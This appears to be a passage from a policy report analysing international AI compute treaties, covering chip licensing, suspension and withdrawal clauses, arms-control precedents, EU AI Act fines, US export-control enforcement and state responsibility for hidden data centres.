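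Deliberate misuse is the greater worry. If A's hospitals, banks and armed forces use licensed chips, B could threaten to shut down those chips in an unrelated dispute, such as one over fishing rights. Baker and colleagues therefore urge caution with verification tools that can also enforce penalties, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

That safeguard is easy to confuse with a proposal that has the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues mention chips that need approval from several parties to keep running. If every approval is necessary, any single party can stop the chips by refusing. To protect A from B acting alone, the rule must require several parties to refuse before the chips stop.

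Suppose that A, B and three other states hold signing keys, and that a licence needs any three signatures. A will always sign for itself, so its chips stop only if at least three of the other four refuse. If B refuses, two of the three outsiders must also refuse. If each outsider judges the evidence separately, and would refuse 60% of the time if A had cheated and 5% of the time if it had not, B's refusal would lead to A losing its licence in about 65% of cases where A had cheated and 0.7% of cases where it had not. A is less protected from a wrongful penalty if the outsiders all rely on intelligence from B, and the penalty for cheating is less certain if two of them are A's allies.

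In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for a global "pause button" for AI training but concede that some of the hardware mechanisms are not ready for deployment. Scher and colleagues think that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. The millions of chips already in use would need new firmware or have to be replaced. Governments may also not want chips that can be disabled remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia said that its products contain no kill switches.

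If states do adopt licences, they should at least avoid switches that can permanently shut off another state's clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest giving the United States and China such switches over each other's clusters, as an option for parties worried about withdrawal. A permanent shutdown after a false alarm destroys the chips' value and leaves A with nothing to regain by complying. It would also fit badly with the legal preference for reversible countermeasures.

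### A suspension clause for A and B

Suppose that A and B have added the yearly deliveries of chips and minerals to their treaty. A suspension clause then has to settle what triggers a suspension, what it covers, who decides, how long it lasts and how it ends. It could read:

> If a party commits a material breach, or refuses an investigation triggered by repeated minor breaches, the other party may send it a notice with the evidence and a list of the repairs needed, and sends a copy to the panel. Seven days later, the party that gave notice may withhold all or part of the deliveries it owes under this treaty. The panel has one member from each party and three from other states, whom the parties choose together before the treaty takes effect. Members serve until their successors take office. Any three members may reduce or end a suspension. A suspension ends when inspectors confirm the repairs,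 or after 90 days unless three members vote to renew it. Reports, inspections, record-keeping and the training limit continue throughout. If the panel finds that there was no breach, the party that gave notice makes up the missed deliveries within 30 days and adds 5%.

The suspension takes effect unless A finds three votes to stop it, so A can't block it alone. After 90 days it ends unless B finds three votes to continue it, so B can't prolong a weak case for years. B can also choose a partial suspension, which the Europeans could not do with Iran.

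The list of repairs may contain only steps that A can take and that concern the breach. When Putin suspended New START, he said Russia would first need to know how the British and French arsenals would count. The United States could not have met that condition by correcting anything it had done under the treaty. If A has destroyed the logs that B wants, the list should include something else instead, such as extra visits for a year.

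Panel members stay until their successors arrive so that neither party can block the panel by leaving a seat empty. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Without this rule, B could disable A's protection in the first 90 days by refusing to replace a member, and A could do the same later to make every suspension lapse.

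The clause would not stop a training run already under way, because A could continue with the chips it has. To stop the run, B would need a shutdown during the inquiry. The suspension gives A a reason to let inspectors in and keep letting them in, but it may not be strong enough. A government that thinks a forbidden model is worth more than a year's chips will accept the loss, as Assad's government accepted the loss of its vote. B would still have inspectors at A's other sites, and the draft clause on material breach lets B wait without losing its right to end the treaty.

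## Withdrawal and what follows it

A state can also leave an agreement without claiming that anyone has broken it, usually under an exit clause. The A–B treaty doesn't yet have one. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party to a treaty with no exit clause can withdraw only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice.

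Leaving out an exit clause doesn't reliably keep states in a treaty. The UN Charter has none, yet Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) notes that Indonesia returned within a few years and accepted the UN's description of its absence as a pause in cooperation. A state that left a compute agreement for a few years could train many models in that time.

### Leaving without a breach

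Most arms control treaties let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The withdrawing state alone judges whether such events have occurred, so in practice it only has to claim a serious reason. Most treaties in other fields don't require a reason. According to Helfer, notice of withdrawal is usually a letter of two or three paragraphs.

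The extraordinary event need not be a breach. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, threats that Russia had not caused. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives as the typical case a non-member state buying enough chips to catch up with the members.

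If the agreement has an exit clause, B could also call A's late report an extraordinary event and withdraw. The rule on material breach would then mainly affect how quickly B could leave. Under the draft clause, B could leave 21 days after a material breach, but would otherwise have to wait out the full notice period.

### What a notice period buys

Two draft AI treaties copy the arms control formula. Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) requires a withdrawing state to give six months' notice and describe the events that made it leave. Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months' notice but no description. Both notice periods have precedents. The last two columns of the table below show what a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do during the notice period, at 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip.

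| Notice | Older treaties | Possible computation | Runs at the A–B limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 |
| 6 months | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, INF missile treaty, Open Skies | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 |
| 12 months | Outer Space Treaty, 2017 nuclear ban treaty | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 13 |
| 24 months | Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP | 25 |

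(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X sets three.)

The treaty still binds A during the notice period, so a run above the limit would be a breach and B's inspectors could still look for it. But B has less to threaten A with, because a state that is about to leave cares little about losing next year's chip deliveries or about the end of a treaty it no longer wants.

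In the repeated game, suppose as before that cheating brings A an extra gain of 2 in a month, and that B ends the treaty at the first alarm. Once A has given notice, it complies until two months remain and then cheats in both, because it has too little left to lose. This holds whether the notice period is three months or twelve. In those last two months, A has time for two forbidden runs at the large site.

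A can also prepare lawfully. The A–B treaty doesn't limit chips, so A could install another 400,000 H100s at the site during the notice period. A could then start its first run at the old limit the morning after leaving, and the run would take about six days instead of 29.

Notice gives B a warning, but its value depends on what B can do before the withdrawal takes effect. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale will take twelve months. With three months' notice, B could not finish a new site before A was free of the agreement.

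### North Korea leaves twice

In March 1993, North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. A 1994 deal with the United States kept its plutonium programme frozen for eight years.

The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and halted oil deliveries. North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty after all. It said it had to wait only one more day because it had served the rest of its notice period in 1993. Many other parties to the treaty, including the United States, don't accept that it left lawfully.

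The legal objection had little practical effect. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test and almost four years after its exit. Scher and colleagues cite those sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has already left, but concede that they didn't stop the programme. A and B could at least close the loophole by requiring a suspended notice period to restart in full.

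### The United States leaves two treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violations. It later claimed that the missile's range was below 500 km. The two sides argued for more than four years, and neither had the right to send inspectors.

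In February 2019 the United States suspended its duties under the INF Treaty, alleging a material breach by Russia, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the exit clause. Russia suspended its own duties in reply. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and on 18 August the United States tested a type of ground-launched missile that the treaty had banned. It could test so soon partly because it had begun research on such missiles in 2017, as the treaty allowed. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, but abandoned that promise in August 2025.

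The American withdrawal from Open Skies is more relevant to the question of minor breaches, because the American complaints were mostly about access. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad to 500 km, restricted flights near two breakaway regions of Georgia, and refused a flight over a military exercise in 2019. The United States gave notice in May 2020 and left that November, against the wishes of most of its allies, who stayed in the treaty.

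Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their photographs to Washington. It wasn't satisfied with the answers and left in December 2021, thirteen months after the United States and two months before it invaded Ukraine. Restrictions on flights over a small part of Russia's territory had led to the end of flights over all of it.

Supporters of the exit argued that American satellites already supplied better pictures and that Russia was learning more from its flights than the United States was. They may have been right about the United States, but members with few satellites of their own lost more. B would face a similar choice if A kept B's inspectors out of two data centres, because leaving in protest would end B's access to the other 98.

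### How often states leave

Few exits are as dramatic as these, and exits are rare in general. UN records from 1945 to 2010 show 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties and only 572 unilateral exits, about one for every 130 ratifications. This doesn't prove that exit clauses restrain states, because many treaties demand little, and a state that dislikes a treaty may find it easier to ignore it than to leave.

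Leaving does harm a state, however. The political scientist Schmidt used data on treaties registered with the UN and found that after a state leaves a treaty, the other members ratify fewer agreements with it. He attributes this to damaged relations with those members, not to a general reputation for unreliability. If he is right, the harm would be greatest for a state that left an agreement with its main partners and smaller for one, like North Korea, that had few partners to lose.

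Governments seem to choose their exit terms with some care. Helfer reviewed drafting guides from the UN and other organisations and found six main types of exit rule, ranging from permission to leave at any time to no mention of leaving at all. He would have expected much less variety if drafters were copying a standard paragraph. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, analysed notice periods in 86 agreements. Finke reads their data as placing a four-month period at the 28th percentile, so most of the agreements require a longer wait.

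### Surrendering the chips

Miotti's draft lets a leaving state keep its hardware. Scher and colleagues would make the state prove, during the twelve months of notice, that it won't be able to train or deploy dangerous AI afterwards. Under international supervision, it would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to a place abroad that the executive council approved, or make the chips permanently unusable. The same would apply to advanced chip-making equipment. If A's 100 data centres held 10,000 H100s each, the chips would be worth about $31 billion at the 2025 price.

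Under the draft, only states that accept monitoring may own such clusters, so a state that stops accepting monitoring loses its right to the chips. The rule would also prevent a state from building up a chip industry with other members' help and then leaving with it. The council could cap the number of chips that members produce to make a quick exit less useful.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than any they readily found in older treaties. A partial precedent is Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009, which encouraged countries that export nuclear equipment to reserve a right to take it back if the buyer ended its inspection agreement. But that resolution concerns imported equipment, and under the draft a state would also lose what it had made itself.

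The drafters also have doubts about their own terms. They call it "challenging" in practice to create barriers to withdrawal, citing North Korea as the example. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also say they are "not well-versed in international law".

The main weakness is that a state leaving to train a forbidden model has a strong incentive to keep its chips. The United States designs most of the world's AI chips and China has its own chip industry, so the two most important members would be the hardest to deprive of chips. The earlier version at least let a majority of a 15-member council make most decisions. The later draft requires consensus, and Article XV doesn't specify whether a departing council member keeps its vote on where its own chips should go.

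Scher and colleagues leave stronger measures out of the draft, such as mutual shutdown switches for American and Chinese clusters. They also mention putting important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy the chips if the owner withdrew from the agreement.

The switches are dangerous even without a false alarm. A government planning to leave the agreement could try to disable them before giving notice, and a rival that suspected this would have a reason to use its own switch first. Placing data centres abroad avoids that problem but gives the host country considerable power over the owner.

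### Do hard exits keep states in or out?

Helfer describes the choice as a trade-off between getting states to sign and keeping them committed afterwards. An easy exit makes states more willing to join, and perhaps to accept deeper commitments, because they can leave if the treaty turns out badly. But it also tempts them to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and makes other members reluctant to invest in a treaty that may not last. A hard exit has the opposite effects, and may keep states from signing at all.

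A right to withdraw after a long notice period might give each state some insurance against bad luck and the others some protection from a sudden departure. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out this argument for environmental treaties. But a state that leaves a climate treaty can't do much extra damage in a few months, while one that leaves a compute treaty can train several models above the old limit.

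Scher and colleagues expect states to accept their terms because those outside the coalition couldn't buy AI chips, and having monitored chips would be better than having none. That is plausible for a country that imports its chips and faces an existing coalition. It doesn't explain why the United States and China would sign first, when neither would yet face such pressure.

A hard exit may also make secret cheating more attractive than open withdrawal. If A leaves honestly under the draft, it loses all its chips, worth $31 billion. If it stays, cheats and loses the chips only if caught, a 60% chance of detection gives an expected loss of about $19 billion. The draft presumably counters this incentive by exposing a cheat to worse consequences than the loss of its chips. Still, B would probably prefer that A announce its withdrawal and let inspectors observe it. Helfer similarly treats public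 withdrawal as showing some respect for the law, compared with quietly evading it.

### A fixed term instead

Finke would limit how long states are bound instead of punishing them for leaving. He imagines an agreement between the NATO countries and China that limits training compute for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit safely. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave earlier by giving four months' notice.

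Finke's notice period protects the leaving state, unlike the one in the Scher draft, which protects everybody else. He chose four months so that a member could respond in time if an outsider built a data centre at the fastest known pace. He would leave out the exit clause altogether if no outsider were able to develop frontier AI. A and B should therefore consider who else might catch up before they agree on the length of the notice period.

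A five-year agreement is easier to sign than a permanent one, and a government that dislikes it may prefer to wait for it to lapse. But the end date creates the same problem as a notice of withdrawal. Finke concedes that companies which expected the limit to lapse would spend the last years preparing for that. He also assumes that members can't switch off one another's chips and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may not be enough once everyone knows the agreement is ending.

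### Force as a last resort

A state that withdrew without surrendering anything would still be subject to Article XII of the Scher draft, which applies to members, former members and states that never joined. The article authorises "Protective Actions", which can include military force, where there is credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or is about to.

Force is meant to be the last resort, used only after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies. A state that uses force must publicly explain its purpose, keep its response proportionate and stop once the threat has gone, and the executive council reviews the action. Scher and colleagues argue that an explicit threat of force deters better than an implied one, and that stating it in the agreement allows the agreement to limit misuse.

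The UN Charter is a serious obstacle to using force. Article 2(4) forbids states from using force against one another, and the main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence. The draft relies on self-defence under Article 51, which recognises the right "if an armed attack occurs", but training a model is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a dangerous model might be years away from harming anyone, and its makers might intend no harm. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

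A new treaty can't override the UN Charter's limits on the use of force, because the Charter prevails over other agreements. The members' promise to refrain from reprisals also wouldn't bind states outside the treaty. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but the United States and China could each veto that.

The danger of escalation is at least as great. The draft describes these actions as escalatory, and if the United States or China withdrew, the target would have nuclear weapons. A false alarm that would idle A's chips for a few days during an inquiry could start a war under Article XII. Force can also leave inspectors knowing less, as when the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 attacks.

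Scher and colleagues put the chance of human extinction from AI high enough that a limited strike could be the lesser evil. Their case is much stronger to anyone who shares that estimate. But even then, a threat to attack a nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could cause the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

### An exit clause for A and B

A and B could aim for something between Miotti's terms and those of Scher and colleagues:

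> Either party may withdraw if extraordinary events related to this treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give six months' notice and describe the events. If it suspends the notice, the six months start again from the beginning. During the notice period, the leaving party receives no deliveries under this treaty, may not install more AI chips, and must admit inspectors to any site within one day. Before it leaves, it must return or disable all chips it received under this treaty. Both parties continue to send reports and admit inspectors for twelve months after the exit.

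The freeze on new chips would prevent A from cutting its first run after the exit to six days. If faster inspections raised the detection rate in the repeated game from 60% to 90%, A would cheat only in the final month instead of the final two. That month is still long enough for one forbidden run at the largest site, which is one reason to continue inspections after the exit.

The Energy Charter Treaty is a precedent for duties that outlast membership, since it protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. A might still refuse the inspectors, but it would breach a binding duty by doing so, and B would learn of the refusal within a day. A would also keep the chips it had made or bought elsewhere. The clause therefore can't stop A from training a larger model after it leaves, but it makes B more likely to find out.

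The clause would also make it harder to withdraw on a pretext. If B wanted to leave over a late report, it would have to wait six months, go without the minerals that A delivers and keep its own data centres open to A's inspectors for another year. If A committed a material breach, B could leave in 21 days and none of these conditions would apply.

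## Penalties for companies and the responsibility of their governments

The clauses for A and B treat A as the party that breaks the treaty, but companies run many of the largest AI data centres, and a company could also file a report late or refuse to let inspectors in. A company is bound by the law that implements the treaty, and its breach does not end that law. For a company, the closest equivalent to termination of the treaty is losing something it needs, such as a licence, a supply of chips or access to a market.

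One of the main arguments for leniency is weaker when the penalty falls on a company. If B ends the treaty, it loses its inspectors, but a regulator that withdraws one company's licence keeps its powers over every other company and usually over that one too. Penalising the company does not settle whether A has to answer to B for what the company did.

### Fines and market access under the EU AI Act

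Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the A–B limit. Crossing that threshold is legal, but Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that the model will cross it. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the two weeks will often start before training ends. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing a systemic risk.

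The Commission can then take steps similar to those proposed for A and B. It can request documents and information under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, using an online interface or other technical means of access, including the source code. Under Article 93 it can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that has to withdraw a model loses the European market for it but is still bound by the Act.

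Article 101 sets the fines. The ceiling is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it is the same for all of these failures, if intentional or negligent:

- breaking the Act's duties, including the duty to notify;
- withholding information or supplying false information;
- refusing access for an evaluation;
- ignoring a corrective measure.

Procedural and substantive breaches therefore carry the same maximum. Other EU rules set a much lower one for procedural failures:

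| Rules | Maximum for a substantive breach | Maximum for false information |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models (Article 101) | 3% of turnover or €15 million | The same |
| AI Act, most other companies (Article 99) | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other duties | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Competition law | 10% of turnover | 1% of turnover |

As with refused inspections under the A–B treaty, a developer cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing access, because a single ceiling applies. The Commission can still impose a smaller fine for a late notice than for concealing a danger, because it must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of each failure and keep the fine proportionate.

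Fines for obstructing an inspection can be large even when the legal maximum is low, as in European competition law. In 2006 inspectors sealed a room of documents overnight at the German energy company E.ON Energie and found the seal broken the next morning. The company suggested innocent causes, including vibration and a cleaning product. The European Commission fined it €38 million without having to prove that anyone had entered the room. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted messages during an inspection. This was half of what the fine would otherwise have been, because the company had admitted the deletion and helped to recover the messages.

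A ceiling of 3% may still be too low to deter a very profitable violation. If a developer would gain €2 billion from breaking a rule and has a 60% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed €3.3 billion to deter it. The Act allows a fine that large only if the developer's turnover is above €111 billion. The ceiling is weakest against a young company that has raised billions from investors but sells little. If its turnover is below €500 million, the most it can be fined is €15 million, roughly the price of 500 H100s in 2025. For such a company, the threat of having its model withdrawn from the market matters more, unless it never meant to sell the model in Europe.

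The duties on developers have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to tell how it will use its discretion.

### Chips sold on conditions

American export rules rely more on controlling supply than on fines. For two years they included a scheme that resembled an inspection agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let approved data centres abroad receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to supply a customer list and a security plan. Once approved, they had to file periodic reports and accept on-site inspections, according to Capacity Media's *What is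 the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* The host country also had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

A committee of American government departments decided who qualified. It needed a unanimous vote to approve a company but only a majority to remove one. Countries would not readily accept those terms in a treaty, but a company that wants chips may have little choice.

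The November 2026 rule on remote access abolished the scheme, although the general programme for validated end users remains, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A company in the general programme can lose its status without breaking any condition. Three chipmakers operating in China, including subsidiaries of Samsung and SK hynix, lost theirs on 31 December 2025. The Commerce Department presented the change as closing a loophole, not as a punishment. The Bureau expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year as a result, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025). A company that may lose its status anyway has less to protect by filing accurate reports, which weakens its incentive to comply.

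### What the November rule asks of data centres

Under the November rule, the duty to know a data centre's customers continues after the chips arrive. If a centre starts giving Chinese companies more computing power than the threshold allows, its operator needs a licence, even if someone else imported the chips. The capacity of sites that work as a single pool is added together, so the operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing customers among linked buildings.

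The duty also extends to customers' customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary if, for example, a Singaporean firm rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

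The rule is in force but open to comment until 19 January, and its legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. It then supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that the Bureau has authority for every part of the rule. If a court agreed, some data centres could lawfully refuse to say who their users are.

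### Reporting errors and diverted chips

Most export-control duties carry strict liability, so a company can break them without knowing it, though intent can raise the penalty. A 2026 guide for data-centre operators on Mondaq puts the maximum civil fine at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value involved, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties include fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The government can also deny a company all export privileges or put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

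| Conduct | Likely weight | Consequence available |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's monthly report has a wrong product code | Minor | A correction or a civil fine |
| A data centre can't say who its customers are | Serious until explained | No further chips without a licence |
| A data centre keeps serving Chinese companies above the threshold without a licence | Serious | Export restrictions and fines |
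| A buyer secretly passes chips to a forbidden user | Grave | Fines of twice the chips' value, prosecution, the Entity List |

The first row is riskier than it looks. A supplier can ship chips without a licence to an American-owned data centre in Malaysia or Brazil only if it files a monthly report listing the parties, product, quantity and date by the first business day of the next month. On a strict reading, missing that deadline breaks the condition and makes the shipment itself unlicensed. For 10,000 H100s at the 2025 price, a penalty of twice the value would be about $625 million. The Bureau would be very unlikely to demand that for a report filed a day late, but the supplier would be relying on the Bureau's restraint. A better rule would set a small fixed fine for reporting failures and leave the shipment lawful unless the failure concealed a forbidden user.

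Companies also need to be able to admit mistakes safely. The Bureau now says that a licence was already required if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that read the law differently to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past arrangements "contestable", so these companies have to decide whether to report something that may not have been an offence.

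### Megaspeed and the decision to cut off supply

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, shows how these penalties work in practice. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* in The Korea Times. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singapore police together inspected the company's premises.

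The US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia had stopped its sales. It will normally refuse licences to supply them. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* reports that the government cited a "significant risk" that the companies were involved, or would become involved, in diversion. This is a much lower standard than proof. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* reports that one of the seven, an Alibaba subsidiary, denies diverting any chips and that Alibaba plans a legal challenge.

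It is unclear how much the listing will achieve. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that it has almost no effect because the Bureau did not extend it to chips made outside the United States (reported in German in HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). The gap may be narrower than he suggests, since the Bureau still controls many foreign-made AI chips under a separate worldwide rule.

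The delay may have had political causes. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a quarrel with China. The IAEA's Board had similar reasons for restraint over South Korea and Egypt. Penalties on companies evidently don't remove this political reluctance to enforce. A licence that lapses by default would reduce it, because the company's supply would stop unless officials decided to renew it.

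### When a company acts for the state

Under the law of state responsibility, a state is generally not responsible for a company's conduct. The International Law Commission's 2001 Articles make several exceptions. A state is responsible when the company exercises governmental authority granted by the state's law, when the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later acknowledges and adopts the company's conduct as its own.

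The Commission's commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the state used its ownership to bring about the conduct in question. Financial support alone does not make a state responsible either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States because it had no proof of effective control over the operations in which they occurred. By that standard, if a company in A hid a cluster that it had built with government subsidies, B would have to show that the government directed or controlled the hiding, and B is unlikely to obtain evidence of that.

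Adoption is easier to prove because it happens in public. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the Court did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act, but it found that Iran had broken its own duty to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it, the occupation also became Iran's act.

### When a government should have known

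A state can be responsible even when a private party's conduct is not attributable to it, if the state failed to take reasonable care to prevent or stop that conduct. Lawyers call this standard of care due diligence. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice explained that a government must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise private operators.

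The Court found that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties by authorising the mill without first informing the joint river commission. It found no breach of the duties on pollution and refused to have the mill dismantled, holding that a declaration of Uruguay's wrongdoing was a sufficient remedy. This was reasonable because experts could still measure the mill's discharges, but a declaration would be less reassuring if the case involved an undeclared data centre whose logs no longer exist.

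An older case makes B's claim easier to prove. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody could show who had laid the mines. The Court held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines, but that a victim state shut out of the territory could rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. It found that Albania had watched the channel so closely that it must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. The Court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy later swept the channel for mines without permission. B could likewise argue from indirect evidence, but could not send its own agents into A's data centre to collect more without A's permission.

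Indirect evidence of a cluster of 20,000 H100s could be strong. The cluster would draw roughly 20 megawatts, so the electricity company would know about it. Customs might also have a record if the chips were imported.

The November chip rule applies a rough version of due diligence without a treaty. The United States will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", a standard it alone interprets, and may restrict their exports to America or their access to chips. Singapore has investigated whether servers sent to Malaysia went elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore, and Malaysia is examining whether chips left its territory. A careful host government would cite such investigations as evidence that it had not tolerated evasion.

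### A duty to detect and report

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state must prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the treaty bans. It must also declare relevant private chemical plants, which inspectors may then visit. A stronger proposal for AI would require host governments to detect violations on their territory and report them to the other parties. Whether governments would do so depends on the consequences they would face for reporting.

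Suppose a company in A has a hidden cluster, and B will find it 60% of the time if A doesn't report it. A's full penalty is 10. A's expected loss, leaving out the cost of searching, depends on the rule:

| Rule | A doesn't look | A finds the cluster and hides it | A finds the cluster and reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers only for clusters it knew about | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A answers in full for every cluster | 6 | 6 | 10 |
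| A answers for every cluster, but loses only 2 if it reports first | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| A answers unless it searched properly and reported what it found | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Under the first rule, A gains nothing by searching and might prefer not to know. The table even assumes that B can prove A knew about a cluster it hid, which would often be difficult. The second rule would make A keep quiet about anything it found. Only the last two rules reward A for both searching and reporting. The last is fairer to an honest government, but A and B would have to agree on what a proper search includes. It could include checks of large power connections, chip imports and data-centre permits, along with protection for employees who report a hidden site.

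### The hidden cluster as a company secret or a state project

The A–B treaty does not settle what happens if a company hid the 20,000 chips. A must declare its data centres, but the text doesn't specify whether that includes sites A doesn't know about. A must also not "allow" a forbidden training run, but a government that doesn't know about a run has arguably not allowed it. The draft clause on material breach, by contrast, is too broad. It counts any failure to declare 10,000 H100s or more, so B could end the treaty because a company had deceived both governments.

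| Who was behind the cluster | Is the company's conduct A's own? | Has A failed in its own duties? |
|---|---|---|
| A company, despite a proper search by A | No | Only if the treaty makes A answer for every site |
| A company, while officials ignored its power use | No | Yes, through lack of care |
| A state-owned company acting for its own profit | Probably not | Depends on how carefully A supervised it |
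| A company under a ministry's orders | Yes | Yes |
| A company whose secret A later discovered and protected | Yes, if A adopted the project as its own | Yes |

B faces the same danger in every row until the chips stop running. The treaty should therefore require A to shut down the cluster, whoever owns it, within 48 hours of learning about it, secure its records and admit inspectors. If A does all this and had made the agreed searches, the incident shouldn't count as a material breach. The company would lose its chips and its operating licence, and the treaty would continue. If A had skipped the searches, B could suspend deliveries. If A ordered the concealment, or protects the cluster after discovering it, B should also have the right to end the treaty.

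A could abuse this distinction by running secret projects through private companies and blaming the companies when B found a project. A second hidden cluster of this size within five years should therefore count as a material breach by A, even if A again denies knowing about it. Fines do not protect against a state project, because A could quietly repay a company it had fined for following its orders.

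The hardest case is a company that completed a forbidden training run before anyone found the cluster. Shutting down the company doesn't remove the advantage if A's army or intelligence service can still use the model. A should have to seal the model immediately, in the presence of B's inspectors, and delete it after they have examined the records. If A keeps the model for its own use, it is benefiting from the company's breach and has also breached the agreement itself.
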